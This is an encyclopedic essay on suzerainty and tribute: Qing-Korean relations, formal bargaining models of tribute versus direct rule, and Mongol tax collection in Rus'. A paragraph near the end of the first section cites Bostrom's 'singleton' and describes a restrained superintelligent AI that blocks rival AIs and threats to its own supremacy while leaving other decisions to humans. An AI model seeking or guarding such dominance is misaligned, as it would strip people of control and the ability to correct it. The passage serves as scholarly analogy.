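# Tributary systems and suzerainty: dominating other states without administering them

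## What suzerainty and tribute mean

Suzerainty is a relationship between two states in which the stronger one controls the weaker one's foreign and military policy but leaves its internal government to local rulers. In January 1637, Korea entered such a relationship with the Qing, the Manchu dynasty that would soon take China from the Ming. A Qing army had besieged King Injo of Joseon, as the Korean kingdom then called itself, in a mountain fortress with too little food, and Injo surrendered. He handed over the seals that the Ming emperor had issued to him, adopted the Qing calendar and sent two princes as hostages. He promised yearly tribute, troops and supplies for Qing campaigns, and the same rituals of submission he had performed for the Ming. He also promised not to build fortresses or shelter anyone who fled from Qing territory. Injo then went back to governing Korea, and the Qing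 installed no governor and sent no tax collectors.

In this relationship the Qing emperor was the suzerain (from the Old French for "above" and "supreme") and Joseon was the vassal, a word for either the subordinate state or its ruler. Tribute is a payment in money, goods or people that the subordinate ruler raises himself and hands over. It differs from a tax in who collects it. Injo's officials gathered what Korea owed by whatever methods he chose, and the Qing court dealt only with what they delivered. Some tribute was a serious drain on the payer, and some was a token, such as the golden flower that rulers on the Malay Peninsula sent to the kings of Siam.

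Under direct rule, the opposite of suzerainty, the dominant power's own officials govern and tax. Indirect rule is control through local rulers who keep their own administration. Suzerainty is one form of indirect rule, which also includes control through local rulers deep inside an empire who answer to the centre for how they govern at home. Hegemony is dominance over other states' external conduct, with or without tribute, and a hegemon need not claim a title. The Romans of the late Republic told the kings around the Mediterranean whom they could fight, but called them "allies and friends"; scholars coined the phrase "client king" much later.

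*Suzerainty, Semi-Sovereignty, and International Legal Hierarchies on China's Borderlands* (2020) treats suzerainty as one type of "semi-sovereignty", a now obsolete legal category for entities with limited sovereignty, and notes that people often use the word for China's traditional authority in Tibet and Mongolia. Modern international law treats a state as either sovereign or not, with no category in between. In 2008 David Miliband, then British foreign secretary, called the word an anachronism when he dropped Britain's old position that China was merely Tibet's suzerain. For the historical cases, describing who controlled what is more useful than applying the legal label.

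### Two questions and four arrangements

One classification in international relations theory distinguishes forms of domination by whether the subordinate state keeps its external sovereignty and by how its wealth reaches the dominant power. A state has external sovereignty if it acknowledges no superior and acts abroad in its own name. This has practical value, since a recognised state can make alliances, raise foreign loans and attract military aid. As for wealth, either the subordinate hands it over or the dominant power's own agents take it. A ruler who hands over payments can also withhold part of them, whereas a tax office in another country is secure but expensive to set up.

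The answers combine into four arrangements. A state that keeps its external sovereignty but makes payments to another state is a tributary. In the late eighteenth century, the West African kingdom of Dahomey was independent of its larger neighbour, the Oyo Empire, but sent it cowries, coral, silks, cotton cloth and slaves every year, probably to keep Oyo's raiders away. Oyo collected the cowries, roughly eight million of them, at the border.

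An arrangement is informal and extractive when a foreign power collects taxes in a state that remains formally sovereign. In the early twentieth century, for example, the United States had authority over tax collection in the Dominican Republic, which remained formally independent throughout.

In this scheme, suzerainty means that the subordinate has given up its external sovereignty but still collects and delivers its own payments. The towns under the Alafin, the king of Oyo, could not make war or form alliances. They brought livestock, thatching grass and cowries to a yearly festival in the capital, and decided for themselves how to obtain them. Saki, one of the larger towns, owed two rams and ten bags of cowries.

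In the fourth arrangement, departmental, the subordinate loses both its external sovereignty and its control of the revenue. Tipu Sultan, who ruled Mysore in southern India from 1782 to 1799, moved much of his territory into this category. He pensioned off many of the local tax farmers, who had collected revenue with wide authority of their own, and had state officials assess the land and collect the tax in cash.

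Two limiting cases fall outside these four: a state that pays nothing and obeys nobody, and one so fully absorbed that it no longer exists as a political unit. The same two questions also roughly distinguish an empire from a modern state. An empire is large and relies mostly on what subordinate rulers hand over, while a modern state collects nearly everything itself.

The classification treats external sovereignty as something a state either has or lacks, which fits some cases poorly. Joseon had lost the right to choose its allies and had to supply troops to the Qing, so it counts as a case of suzerainty under this scheme. Yet historians routinely call it a tributary of China, and it conducted its own diplomacy with Japan. The scheme also applies only where authority comes from the centre and the dominant power confirms local rulers in office. It therefore excludes Chinese politics from roughly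 770 to 480 BC, when the lords of the various states met in conference and appointed the hegemon.

### Watson's spectrum

Adam Watson, a British diplomat who became a historian of state systems, distrusted sharp categories of this sort. In *The Evolution of International Society*, Watson (1992) placed relations between states on a spectrum from absolute independence to absolute empire. He regarded both ends as theoretical, because no real system has ever been at either. For convenience, he divided the spectrum into four bands.

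Independent states make the final decisions on both their external and domestic affairs, though alliances and economic pressure always narrow their choices. Under hegemony, a power or group of powers can "lay down the law" about relations between the states of a system while leaving them domestically independent. The five great powers of Europe formed such a group after 1815. Watson stresses that a hegemon has to keep talking to the other states and cannot simply issue orders. Under dominion, an imperial authority also determines part of a state's internal government, but the state remains a separate entity with some control over its affairs. Watson's examples are Herod's kingdom under Augustus, the Indian princes under the British, and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. Empire, the last category, means direct administration from an imperial centre.

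Watson calls suzerainty "a vaguer concept" and does not add it as a fifth band between hegemony and dominion. In international law, the term usually meant that one state exercised political control over another. In many historical settings, it meant a shadowy overlordship with very little practical effect. Some scholars reserved "suzerain system" for a system whose members accept hegemony as legitimate. Defined strictly, as control of another state's foreign and military policy combined with home rule, suzerainty is much the same as Watson's hegemony, usually with a formal title added.

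Suzerainty can slide into dominion, though, and the Qing came close to this in 1666. Two years earlier An Ch'uwon, a Korean whom a Manchu soldier had captured as a boy during the invasion, had escaped from Beijing to Joseon, and the Koreans had neither returned nor reported him. *The Peace Treaty of 1637 and the Manchu-Korean Relations, 1637-1720* recounts that Qing envoys came to investigate the king and his ministers in person, and that the Qing fined the kingdom. The offence was a breach of treaty and so, strictly, a matter between two states, but a king who must explain himself to a foreign investigator in his own capital also loses some authority at home.

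Watson also allowed for movement along his spectrum over time. He compared it to the arc of a pendulum, with the resting point somewhere between hegemony and dominion, and asked whether systems that had swung towards either extreme tended to fall back. He allowed for variation within an empire too, which might have a core of direct administration, then a layer of dominion, then one of hegemony, then states beyond its reach. Oyo looks much like this. The Alafin controlled the capital directly, held the surrounding towns under suzerainty and took tribute from Dahomey. On the northern border he exchanged gifts with states that called him elder brother and were careful to specify that the gifts were not tribute.

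A state's position on the spectrum depends on how far outside control reaches into its decisions, and the amount it pays can vary independently of that control. Dahomey paid heavily but ran its own foreign policy, while the kings under Roman hegemony paid no regular tribute but needed the Senate's consent to start an offensive war.

### What "tributary" runs together

The everyday word "tributary" covers several different obligations, and a dominant power could demand some of them without the others. The most obvious is payment. Control of foreign policy could mean a ban on hostile alliances, a ban on war without permission, or an order to break with a particular patron, as Joseon had to break with the Ming. Military service meant sending men to fight in the suzerain's wars. Korean troops soon joined the Qing attack on Ka Island, a Ming stronghold at the mouth of the Yalu River, although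 their king had been a loyal Ming vassal shortly before.

An arms ban forbids a subordinate state to build or keep specified military forces or defenses. Joseon's ban covered fortresses, and the Koreans partly violated it by building fortifications around the capital and in the north. The ban still restrained them two generations later. King Sukjong (r. 1674–1720) wanted to rebuild the Pukhan Mountain Fortress near the capital and had political backing. According to *The Peace Treaty of 1637 and the Manchu-Korean Relations, 1637-1720*, he abandoned the project more than once because opponents at court warned that it would break the treaty. Qing officials did not have to intervene. Work began only in 1711, after the Qing had given permission for reasons of their own.

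Investiture is the suzerain's formal grant or confirmation of a local ruler's office. It was sometimes only a courtesy, but it could also decide which of two brothers ruled. The Qing wanted the Ming seals of King Injo of Korea because a king who held office by grant of the Ming emperor had a second suzerain.

Ritual submission could give a ruler a place in the dominant state's order as well as humiliate him. Injo knelt three times and bowed nine times before Hong Taiji, the Qing emperor, on a platform built for the occasion. At the meal that followed, he sat closest to the emperor's left, above even a Manchu prince of the highest rank. But ritual alone is poor evidence of control, because Chinese records describe foreign trading parties as tribute bearers whatever the traders themselves thought they were doing.

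The table shows which components some of the main cases had. The entries describe the usual terms, but vassals did not always keep them, and several of these relationships changed a good deal over time.

| Case | Payment | Arms ban | Control of foreign policy | Investiture | Military service | Ritual submission | Who governed locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome and Carthage, 201–149 BC | Yes, a war indemnity in instalments | Yes: warships and elephants | Yes: no war without Rome's consent | No | No fixed duty | No | Carthage's own magistrates |
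| Rome and the Mediterranean kings, c. 189–30 BC | No regular tribute | Sometimes, after a defeat | Yes | Sometimes | On request | No | The kings |
| Golden Horde and Rus', c. 1240–1480 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the khan's court | Rus' princes |
| Ming and Qing China and Vietnam, c. 1428–1885 | Gifts, with gifts in return | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Vietnamese rulers |
| Qing China and Joseon, 1637–1895 | Yes | Yes: fortresses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joseon's kings |
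| Oyo and Dahomey, late 18th century | Yes | None known | No | None known | None known | None known | Dahomey's kings |
| Britain and the Indian princely states, c. 1800–1947 | From many states | In many states | Yes | Yes | From some states | Yes | Princes, under British oversight |

None of the six components appears in every row. Joseon had all six, and Dahomey, as far as anyone knows, had only the payment. The arms bans on Carthage and Joseon each followed a crushing defeat. Such bans were not essential to long domination, because the Golden Horde, the Mongol state on the lower Volga, took tribute from the princes of Rus' (the lands that became Russia, Ukraine and Belarus) for more than two centuries while the princes kept their armies.

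The last column barely changes because the table includes only cases in which local rulers governed. It omits conquests that led straight to direct rule, so it can't show that leaving local government alone worked better than replacing it. It does show that strong states left local government alone in very different settings and with very different demands.

Writers on artificial intelligence have described a similar arrangement. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A veto-only AI, which blocks rival AIs and threats to its position but leaves other decisions to human governments, would be an unusually restrained singleton. Bostrom allowed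 for something like it when he wrote that a superintelligent machine might act merely as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", almost unnoticed in daily life. His definition concerns what the agency is able to do, so an AI that could tax everyone but never did would still qualify. Suzerains had roughly this kind of power over their neighbours, though none ruled the whole world or was without rivals elsewhere.

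## When tribute pays better than administration

After defeating Joseon in 1637, the Qing took tribute from Korea instead of trying to tax it through their own officials. A suzerain who takes tribute loses whatever the local ruler and his collectors keep, but saves the cost of an administration. *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) presents a formal bargaining model of this trade-off. The division into four arrangements, from tributary to departmental, also comes from that model.

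### The bargain

The model has two players, an imperial power and a weaker state that cannot conquer it. D is the value of all the resources, including soldiers and money, that a ruler could extract from the weaker state's territory. The imperial power demands a share t of these resources equal to its probability of winning a war, so if that probability is 0.8, it demands 80% of D. A war over D would on average leave both sides with the same shares, but it would also kill people and use up money, so they do better to agree on the division in advance.

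When the local ruler collects the tribute, only a fraction m of it arrives. Local rulers or collectors keep the rest, (1 − m)tD, which is called leakage. (Strictly, m is the probability that the full payment arrives, which gives the same average.) When the imperial power collects through its own officials, it receives all of tD but pays a fixed cost d for roads, tax offices and garrisons, for displacing the local elite and for putting down uprisings. The last quantity, b, is the security value of controlling the weaker state's foreign policy, which keeps that state from joining the imperial power's enemies.

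The imperial power therefore gets mtD + b under suzerainty and tD − d + b under direct rule. Direct rule pays better only when

d < (1 − m)tD

or in words, when the administration costs less than the leakage it would stop.

Butcher and Griffiths give no figures, so suppose that D is 100, t is 0.8 and m is 0.7. The vassal owes 80 and delivers 56. Leakage is 24, so direct rule pays only if it costs less than 24. If administration cost 15, the imperial power would clear 65, more than the 56 it receives in tribute, and should take over collection. If it cost 30, the imperial power would clear only 50 and should leave the local ruler in place. If m rose to 0.95, the vassal would deliver 76, and direct rule would pay only if it cost less than 4.

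The vassal in this example keeps 44, made up of the 20 it never owed and the 24 it held back. Under direct rule it would keep only the 20. Leakage moves wealth from the suzerain to the vassal, but the cost of direct rule, d, is lost to both. The two sides therefore divide the full 100 under tribute, but only 85 under direct rule if d is 15. If the vassal could bind itself to deliver 70 every year, both sides would do better than under direct rule, since the suzerain would get 70 instead of 65 and the vassal would keep 30 instead of 20. But the suzerain has no reason to believe such a promise, which is why Butcher and Griffiths describe direct rule as an expensive solution to a commitment problem.

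A state that stays independent also has S, the value of its external sovereignty. But it might not survive, so the model multiplies everything it has by p, its probability of surviving. The model sets p to 1 for a vassal, which has its suzerain's protection. The table gives both sides' payoffs, with the example filled in for S = 100, p = 0.9, b = 10 and d = 15.

| Arrangement | Weaker state's payoff | Example | Imperial power's payoff | Example |
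|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tributary | p[S + (1 − t)D + (1 − m)tD] | 129.6 | mtD | 56 |
| Informal extractive | p[S + (1 − t)D] | 108 | tD − d | 65 |
| Suzerainty | (1 − t)D + (1 − m)tD | 44 | mtD + b | 66 |
| Direct rule (departmental) | (1 − t)D | 20 | tD − d + b | 75 |

In the main version of the model, the imperial power makes the first offer and gets the best arrangement the weaker state will accept without going to war. In this example it would prefer direct rule, which is worth 75 to it. The weaker state could fight for tributary status instead, with a one-in-five chance of winning an outcome worth 129.6 to it. If war costs each side 2, fighting is worth about 24 to the weaker state, more than the 20 it would have under direct rule, so it would fight. A war for direct rule is worth only 0.8 × 75 − 2 = 58 to the imperial power, while suzerainty is worth 66 and the weaker state would accept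 it, so the imperial power offers suzerainty. A strong power can therefore settle for suzerainty even where direct rule would bring in more, provided the other side values its independence enough to fight for it.

### War, roads and the cost of governing

The security value b is included in the payoffs from both suzerainty and direct rule, so it does not affect which is better for the suzerain. If a dangerous enemy appears on the frontier and b rises from 10 to 50, both payoffs rise by 40 and the difference between them stays the same. Administration is worth its cost only if it recovers enough leakage, and a suzerain that demands no tribute (t = 0) has none to recover.

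This goes against the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that war made European states because rulers who needed money for armies built administrations to collect it. Butcher and Griffiths reply that rulers always want money. If direct rule would have raised more, a ruler should already have introduced it in peacetime, and if it would not, needing money badly does not make it profitable. This reply is a little too simple because it assumes that rulers know what direct rule would cost them. Butcher and Griffiths do allow that roads and markets may make direct rule worthwhile without rulers noticing until a threatening enemy leads them to experiment.

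"Interaction capacity" does change the comparison. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan and Richard Little use this term for the transport, communication and organisation available in a region. Good roads lower d, while trade and a dense population raise D. If D in the example doubles to 200, leakage doubles from 24 to 48, and an administration costing 30 becomes worth paying for. Military superiority has less effect. It raises t, and therefore leakage, but t cannot exceed 1, so with D at 100 and m at 0.7 the threshold cannot exceed 30.

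War still matters because it makes independence less secure. If the weaker state's chance of surviving alone falls from 0.9 to 0.5, fighting for tributary status is worth only about 12 to it, so it accepts direct rule, which is worth 20. If the chance falls below about 0.3, the state would rather be a vassal than a free tributary and should seek a suzerain. War should therefore speed up centralisation where the imperial power already wants direct rule, and just produce more vassals elsewhere. The prediction that war speeds up centralisation is the model's weakest, because it fails if the weaker state makes the first offer. The predictions about transport and trade hold whichever side makes the first offer.

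### Does better monitoring favour tribute?

A suzerain who can see what a vassal collects has less need to collect it himself. In the model, better roads and faster letters give him this view only if someone uses them to check the payments. Mughal officials in India, for example, assessed the harvest and adjusted the tax to it, which made it harder for local collectors to pretend that the crop had failed. Butcher and Griffiths count such inspection as part of the cost of direct rule, though they admit in a footnote that a suzerain might get better monitoring for less than that full cost.

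In the example, using inspectors to raise m from 0.7 to 0.95 brings in another 20. If the inspectors cost 10, the suzerain nets 66 from tribute before counting b, slightly more than the 65 it would clear from direct rule costing 15, and it leaves the governing to someone else. Butcher and Griffiths suggest that cheap and reliable monitoring could make political systems increasingly decentralised.

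Evidence from colonial Mexico points the other way. Garfias and Sellars (2024), in *Fiscal legibility and state development*, studied what happened when the Spanish Crown suddenly became able to observe silver production. In the early colony the Crown governed much of the territory through encomenderos, members of the local elite who could extract tribute and labour from the population in return for keeping order and collecting revenue. It gradually replaced them with corregidores, salaried officials it could hire and fire. Then in the 1550s refiners began extracting silver with mercury, and the amount of mercury needed per unit of silver was known. The Crown had a monopoly on mercury, so its officials could estimate a district's silver production from mercury sales.

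The Crown moved to direct rule faster in the mining districts. In the working-paper version of *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, Garfias and Sellars (2021) estimate that the proportion of encomiendas that passed to direct rule rose by around 15 percentage points more in mining districts than in other districts.

In their explanation, a ruler cannot tell whether low revenue is due to a lazy collector or a bad year. Under indirect rule he cannot dismiss the collector, so he has to motivate him with a generous share of the revenue, and better information is of no use to him. Under direct rule he can dismiss officials, but with poor information he will often dismiss the wrong ones, at some expense. As his information improves, the threat of dismissal becomes credible and he can pay his officials less. Above a certain level of accuracy, direct rule leaves him better off.

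The disagreement stems from what a ruler can do with information in each model. In the bargaining model, information raises the share of the tribute that arrives, and the imperial power's own officials never steal. In the Mexican model, any collector may shirk, whoever appointed him, and only a direct ruler can act on what he learns. Historical suzerains fall between the two. A suzerain that can fine or depose a vassal king can use good information without administering anything. Without that power, it is in the Crown's position with the encomenderos, who usually held their grants for life and controlled armed men.

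The suzerain's own officials also divert some of the revenue they collect. If only a fraction n reaches the suzerain, the condition for direct rule becomes d < (n − m)tD. With n at 0.9, the threshold in the example drops from 24 to 16. Better monitoring could then favour either direct rule or tribute, depending on which kind of collector it improves more, and that isn't obvious in advance. The Mexican result also comes from inside a colony, where the intermediaries were the Crown's own grantees and not rulers with kingdoms of their own.

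Some of the leakage may be a fee for services. In an earlier paper, *From Conquest to Centralization*, Garfias and Sellars (2017) argued that local potentates kept order in exchange for their share of the tax, and that rulers could replace them once the threat of popular rebellion had fallen. The bargaining model allows for this because d includes the cost of putting down uprisings, so d depends on how rebellious the population is as well as on the state of the roads.

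### Oyo and Mysore

To see whether their predictions were plausible, Butcher and Griffiths compared Oyo and Mysore, which both faced growing military competition in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Interaction capacity was low in Oyo's region and much higher in Mysore's. Both states should have centralised if war by itself produces administration, but only Mysore should have if roads and markets must come first.

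Oyo had no wheeled transport or pack animals. In the savannah of nearby Asante, another West African empire, a caravan travelled at most eight to ten miles a day. At its height in 1780, Oyo covered 18,000 square miles and probably ruled more than 750,000 people, but in a town outside the capital, the Alafin (king) might be represented by only one palace slave, who reported back to him. Tribute was unreliable. In 1775 Kpengla, the king of Dahomey, tried to avoid delivering coral by saying that the European traders had none, and on two other occasions he got away with not paying.

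Even as pressure grew from Dahomey and from the Sokoto Caliphate to the north, Oyo did not replace its vassals with tax officials, except in Egbado. This province lay on the slave-trading route to the port of Porto Novo, and Oyo set up turnpikes there to tax goods in transit, mostly slaves. The historian Robin Law, whose work the case study relies on, attributed this to the growing volume of trade rather than to war. The model allows for this exception because trade had made D large in Egbado and toll gates are among the cheapest ways to collect tax. Archaeological evidence suggests that aggressive neighbours may also have pushed the Igbomina, a people on Oyo's periphery, to unite under Oyo's control, which is roughly what the model predicts when p is low. Oyo had broken up by about 1830.

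Asante did something similar under heavier pressure. It was a rival of the British from 1824 until they conquered it in 1900. In the 1870s its king bought modern rifles and hired Hausa mercenaries. He paid for them by taxing merchants and gold mining around the capital, while the outer provinces went on paying tribute.

Mysore had perhaps six million people, good roads by the standards of the time and a money economy. It fought four wars against the British East India Company and another against its Indian neighbours, the Marathas and Hyderabad. Its vassals were as unreliable as Oyo's. In 1786 Tipu Sultan wrote to the ruler of Savanur that 800,000 rupees were due, and he claimed another 400,000 from the ruler of Kurnool. But Tipu was able to replace many of the tax farmers with officials, which no Alafin could do. After losing nearly half his territory in a treaty of 1792, he divided the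 rest into 37 districts with about 47 civil servants each, and divided each district into 20 or 30 smaller units with about 15 each. If he filled every post, he had at least 12,000 officials.

By the end of Tipu's reign, this bureaucracy absorbed as much as a quarter of the revenue. At that cost, direct rule brings in more than tribute only if over a quarter of the tribute would otherwise have gone unpaid, which is plausible given the arrears. But Tipu did not impose direct rule everywhere. He still collected tribute from the more powerful landlords, some of whom rebelled and sided with the British, and he brought at least seven more kingdoms under his suzerainty.

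Butcher and Griffiths are right to call the case studies "plausibility probes". They have no measurements of D, t, m or d for either state, so the cases can support the direction of the argument but not the inequality itself. Mysore also fits the older explanation, that Tipu centralised because he needed money for his wars. They answer that Oyo needed money too and did not centralise, but Oyo differed from Mysore in many ways besides its roads. The timing is stronger evidence for their argument. Rulers of Mysore had begun displacing the tax farmers by around 1700, and had removed them from the central districts before Tipu's father, Haidar Ali, took power in 1761. The first war with the British began in 1767.

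The gap in transport is also smaller than they claim. They say travel in Mysore was two to eight times as fast as in West Africa, but their own figures for freight are 19 to 24 kilometres a day in Mysore and 13 to 16 in Asante, which is less than double. The ratio comes near eight only if one uses Haidar Ali's army, which could cover 162 kilometres in two days. The difference in loads probably mattered more, since oxen and carts in Mysore moved 150 kilograms or more at a time and traders in Oyo had neither.

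Later research supports the argument's claim about limits on centralisation better than its claim that richer territories are more worth administering. In *Before Colonization*, Butcher and Griffiths (2025) studied non-Western state systems across the nineteenth century and concluded that limits on moving people, goods and ideas capped centralisation, as the model implies. They also found that trade and war led states to decentralise about as often as to centralise. This is unsurprising for war, but the trade result is a problem for the argument, because trade should make a territory richer and so more worth administering. Similarly, in Mexico, Garfias and Sellars found no move towards direct rule in the places that produced cochineal, a red dye, when it became much more profitable. One possible explanation is that trade also enriches vassals, who can then buy weapons. That lowers t, which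 the example held constant while D grew.

### How much a client state can bear

In this model, the suzerain and vassal bargain only once. What the suzerain takes this year has no effect on next year's D, so the model gives it no reason to avoid demanding 80 per cent, even if that would ruin the state that pays. *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games* (Kirk 2025) treats exploitation as a repeated game, with a hegemon and a client state as the example. The client cannot leave the relationship, and it has a stock of political capacity, s, which covers its power to tax, its administrative control and the consent of its people.

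In each period the hegemon observes s and chooses how much to extract, x, whether as tribute, resource concessions or compliance on policy. The client sees x and chooses how much effort, e, to put into governing. Its capacity in the next period is

s′ = f(s, e) − h(x)

where f is the capacity it would have reached if left alone and h is the damage done by extraction. Below a minimum, s_min, the client state collapses. If each unit extracted destroys one unit of capacity, the most the hegemon can take without causing a collapse is

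x ≤ f(s, e) − s_min

Suppose the client collapses below 40, and that from 40 it would recover to 55 by the next period. The hegemon can then take 15 per period indefinitely, but if it takes 20, the client drops to 35 and collapses. The recovery depends on the client's effort, which the hegemon does not control. If the client governs carelessly because it expects to lose whatever it builds up, and recovers only to 48, the limit falls to 8. Kirk leaves open whether heavier extraction makes a client work harder or give up, and how much tribute the hegemon can sustain depends heavily on the answer.

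The hegemon weighs the gain from extracting slightly more now against the client's reduced capacity later, allowing for the change in the client's effort. Sometimes this trade-off alone makes it stop short of the limit, leaving the client some capacity in reserve. When the trade-off favors extracting more than the limit allows, the hegemon takes exactly the amount that holds the client at s_min. In the conclusion, Kirk describes the result as extraction that keeps the regime "just at the viability boundary", but this applies only when the limit binds.

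The model assumes that the client survives. A "sustainable exploitation equilibrium" is defined as an outcome in which the client survives and no other such outcome would be better for both sides. If several outcomes qualify, the equilibrium is the one the hegemon prefers. An impatient hegemon might well prefer to strip the client and let it collapse, but the definition excludes that case. The model therefore gives the most a hegemon can take without destroying its client, but it is not evidence that real hegemons stop there. Its simple form also leaves out bad harvests. A client left with exactly the minimum would fail in the first poor year, so a real suzerain would have to leave a margin.

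Together, the two models suggest that leakage can protect a vassal. Suppose the vassal that owes 80 can spare only 60 a year without collapsing. Paying the full demand would ruin it, but only 56 actually leaves the country, so the relationship can continue. If the suzerain then raises m to 0.95 with better inspectors, 76 leaves and the vassal starts to fail, unless the suzerain also lowers the demand. Leakage protects the vassal only if the money kept back goes into running the country, and a king may prefer to spend it on himself.

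### Enforcement and alliances

In the bargaining model, the imperial power gets all of b at no cost under suzerainty. Real suzerains had to pay for envoys, informers and sometimes an army, and their clients did not always comply. The Koreans, for example, built some of the fortifications that their treaty with the Qing forbade. Kirk includes a general cost of monitoring and coercion, but does not separate the cost of controlling a client's foreign policy from the cost of getting it to pay tribute.

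Once enforcement is taken into account, b no longer cancels out. Suppose a suzerain secures only three quarters of b because its vassal negotiates secretly with the enemy, whereas garrisons and officials on the spot would secure all of it. Direct rule is then the better choice when d < (1 − m)tD + b/4. If b is 10, the threshold rises only from 24 to 26.5. If a serious enemy on the frontier raises b to 60, the threshold rises to 39, and the outside threat becomes a reason to annex. The claim that war alone does not produce administration therefore depends on suzerains controlling their vassals' diplomacy about as well as direct rulers would.

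Both models also have only two players, so no vassal can ally with another. This matters most for t, which depends on the odds of a war against one vassal at a time. If several vassals agreed to fight together and cut their suzerain's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, the tribute it could demand from each would fall from 80 to 50. A suzerain that prevents its vassals from allying protects its income as well as its frontier. Oyo banned its towns from making alliances, and this ban may have been worth more to the Alafin than the rams and cowries they brought him.

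## Collecting tribute through local princes: the Golden Horde and Rus'

In the winter of 1237, a Mongol army under Batu, a grandson of Genghis Khan, reached Riazan, a principality on the south-eastern edge of Rus'. According to the *Novgorod Chronicle*, Batu's envoys (a sorceress and two men) demanded a tenth of everything, including people, princes and horses. The princes of Riazan refused and lost their city. At Torzhok, on the road to Novgorod, the defenders held out against battering rams for two weeks. The Mongols then killed everyone inside, according to a chronicle passage reprinted in *Ways of the World with Sources*. By the end of 1240 they had taken Kiev and most of the other large towns.

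Batu settled at Sarai on the lower Volga, and his successors ruled the Golden Horde from there. He let the princes of Rus' who had survived the conquest keep ruling, instead of replacing them with Mongol governors, once they had travelled to his court and submitted. The historian Thomas Allsen called this rule by "remote control", because the Mongols of the Horde stayed on the steppe, while those in China and Iran lived among their subjects. Allsen also noted that Rus' had no body of trained officials. Halperin, in *On recent studies of Rus' relations with the Tatars*, replies that the khans did not need one, since they could recruit officials from Muslim cities under their rule. He adds that the Kipchaks, the Turkic nomads of the steppe, mattered far more to the khans than Rus' did. Both arguments help to explain why the khans settled for tribute, since the northern forests would have been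 expensive to administer and the khans had closer subjects to attend to.

### The census and the collectors

The Mongols needed a census before they could collect a tenth of anything. The Persian historian Juvayni, who worked for them, wrote that they usually counted a conquered population, divided it into tens, hundreds and thousands, and used these units to levy soldiers, post horses, fodder and money. Census-takers reached north-eastern Rus' in 1257 and probably counted men of working age. Their largest unit, nominally 10,000 taxpayers, was the t'ma (plural t'my).

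Later collectors used the sokha, a measure of how much a household or business could pay. Seleznev (2022), in *Payments by Russian Princes "for All Tatar Protory"*, quotes a mid-fifteenth-century Novgorod charter that lists its equivalents. One sokha was a farm with two horses and a third to help them, or a shop, or a smith, or four labourers without horses. A boat or a salt pan counted as two.

Novgorod, a north-western trading city that elected its own officials and often chose its own prince, had escaped the conquest. *The Chronicle of Novgorod* describes what happened when the census reached the city. In 1257 word came that the Tatars, as people in Rus' called the Mongols and their Turkic subjects, wanted the tithe and the tamga, a duty on trade. Their envoys arrived with Alexander Nevsky, grand prince of Vladimir and the senior prince of the north-east. The citizens gave the envoys presents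 for the khan and sent them away without a census. Alexander's son Vasili, the city's prince, had fled to Pskov when the envoys came. Alexander drove him out and cut off the noses or put out the eyes of the men who had led Vasili astray.

Two winters later, a messenger warned that an army was already waiting in the Vladimir country, and the city agreed to a count. The chronicler thought the warning was false. The census-takers, Berkai and Kasachik, brought their wives and soon feared for their lives, so Alexander ordered the sons of the leading families to guard them at night. The common people said they would rather die than be counted. The boyars, the city's great men, told them to submit, because they expected a charge on every house to be easy on themselves and hard on the poor. The Mongols then rode through the streets writing down houses, took their tribute and left. This was the most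 direct taxation Novgorod experienced under the Horde, and it still depended on a Rus' prince to protect the officials and on the boyars to support the tax.

According to *The Rus′ Principalities* (2023), a chapter in Michal Biran and Hodong Kim's edited history of the Mongol Empire, supervisors called basqaqs oversaw the tribute in the thirteenth century. The Mongols posted similar supervisors in Korea. Tax farmers, mostly Muslim merchants, did much of the collecting. They promised the treasury a fixed sum and kept whatever they could extract above it. *Organization of the Mongol Taxation Policy in the Conquered Lands* (Gatin, Abzalov and colleagues, 2026) reports from the Rus' chronicles that these men took several times the sum due, charged interest and carried off the families of people who could not pay.

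The chroniclers were churchmen who disliked Muslim merchants, and they may have exaggerated. But Gatin and colleagues find similar complaints across the Mongol Empire. In northern China, Yelü Chucai, the chief adviser of Genghis's son Ögedei, persuaded the khan to replace plunder with regular taxes and personally vouched for the Confucian officials who would collect them. Yelü's tomb inscription records that these officials committed abuses and that he had to defend them. Ögedei then tried tax farmers, who could take double the official rate or more.

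In Iran, the governor Arghun set a tax of seven dinars a head in the early 1250s. He soon began raising it as he saw fit, and also turned to tax farmers. Collectors tortured defaulters and forced them to sell their families. They also taxed the same village repeatedly, on the pretext of collecting for future years. Some taxpayers got an order from the central government to stop illegal demands, but local officials then declared them in arrears.

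The most serious attempt to keep collectors honest came at the end of the thirteenth century under Ghazan, the Mongol ruler of Iran. He fixed the tax rates in registers and threatened to execute any governor who changed them and to cut off a hand of the scribe who wrote the order. He also sent inspectors to the provinces, and when taxpayers complained that one had made mistakes, a second official went out to correct the register with him. Iran had an old and literate bureaucracy, but the reform did not last. Provincial governors recovered the right to change the rates soon after Ghazan's death, and by the 1360s Iran's rulers had gone back to tax farming. Gatin and colleagues suggest that the Golden Horde sent out inspectors too, but they infer this from practice elsewhere and admit that no source describes how its khans dealt with dishonest collectors.

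In 1262 the people of Rostov, Vladimir, Suzdal and Yaroslavl rose against the tax farmers, killed some and drove out the rest. Seleznev infers that these four towns were the collection centres. Alexander Nevsky went to the Horde the same year, probably to limit the consequences of the revolt. Khan Berke kept him there over the winter, and he was so ill when he left that he died on the way home in November 1263.

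### Princes as collectors and informers

After the revolts, the right to collect tribute passed gradually to the princes. Nobody recorded the date of the change, but by 1270 a prince's man could at least claim to be collecting for the khan. That year Novgorod expelled its prince, Yaroslav, and sent him a written list of his faults. The list included filling the river with duck-catchers and taking silver from three named citizens, but it did not mention tribute. Yaroslav's man Ratibor then told the khan that the city had driven him and Yaroslav out for demanding the khan's tribute, and the khan sent an army. The army turned back after Yaroslav's brother Vasili hurried to the Horde and said that Novgorod was right and Yaroslav was to blame.

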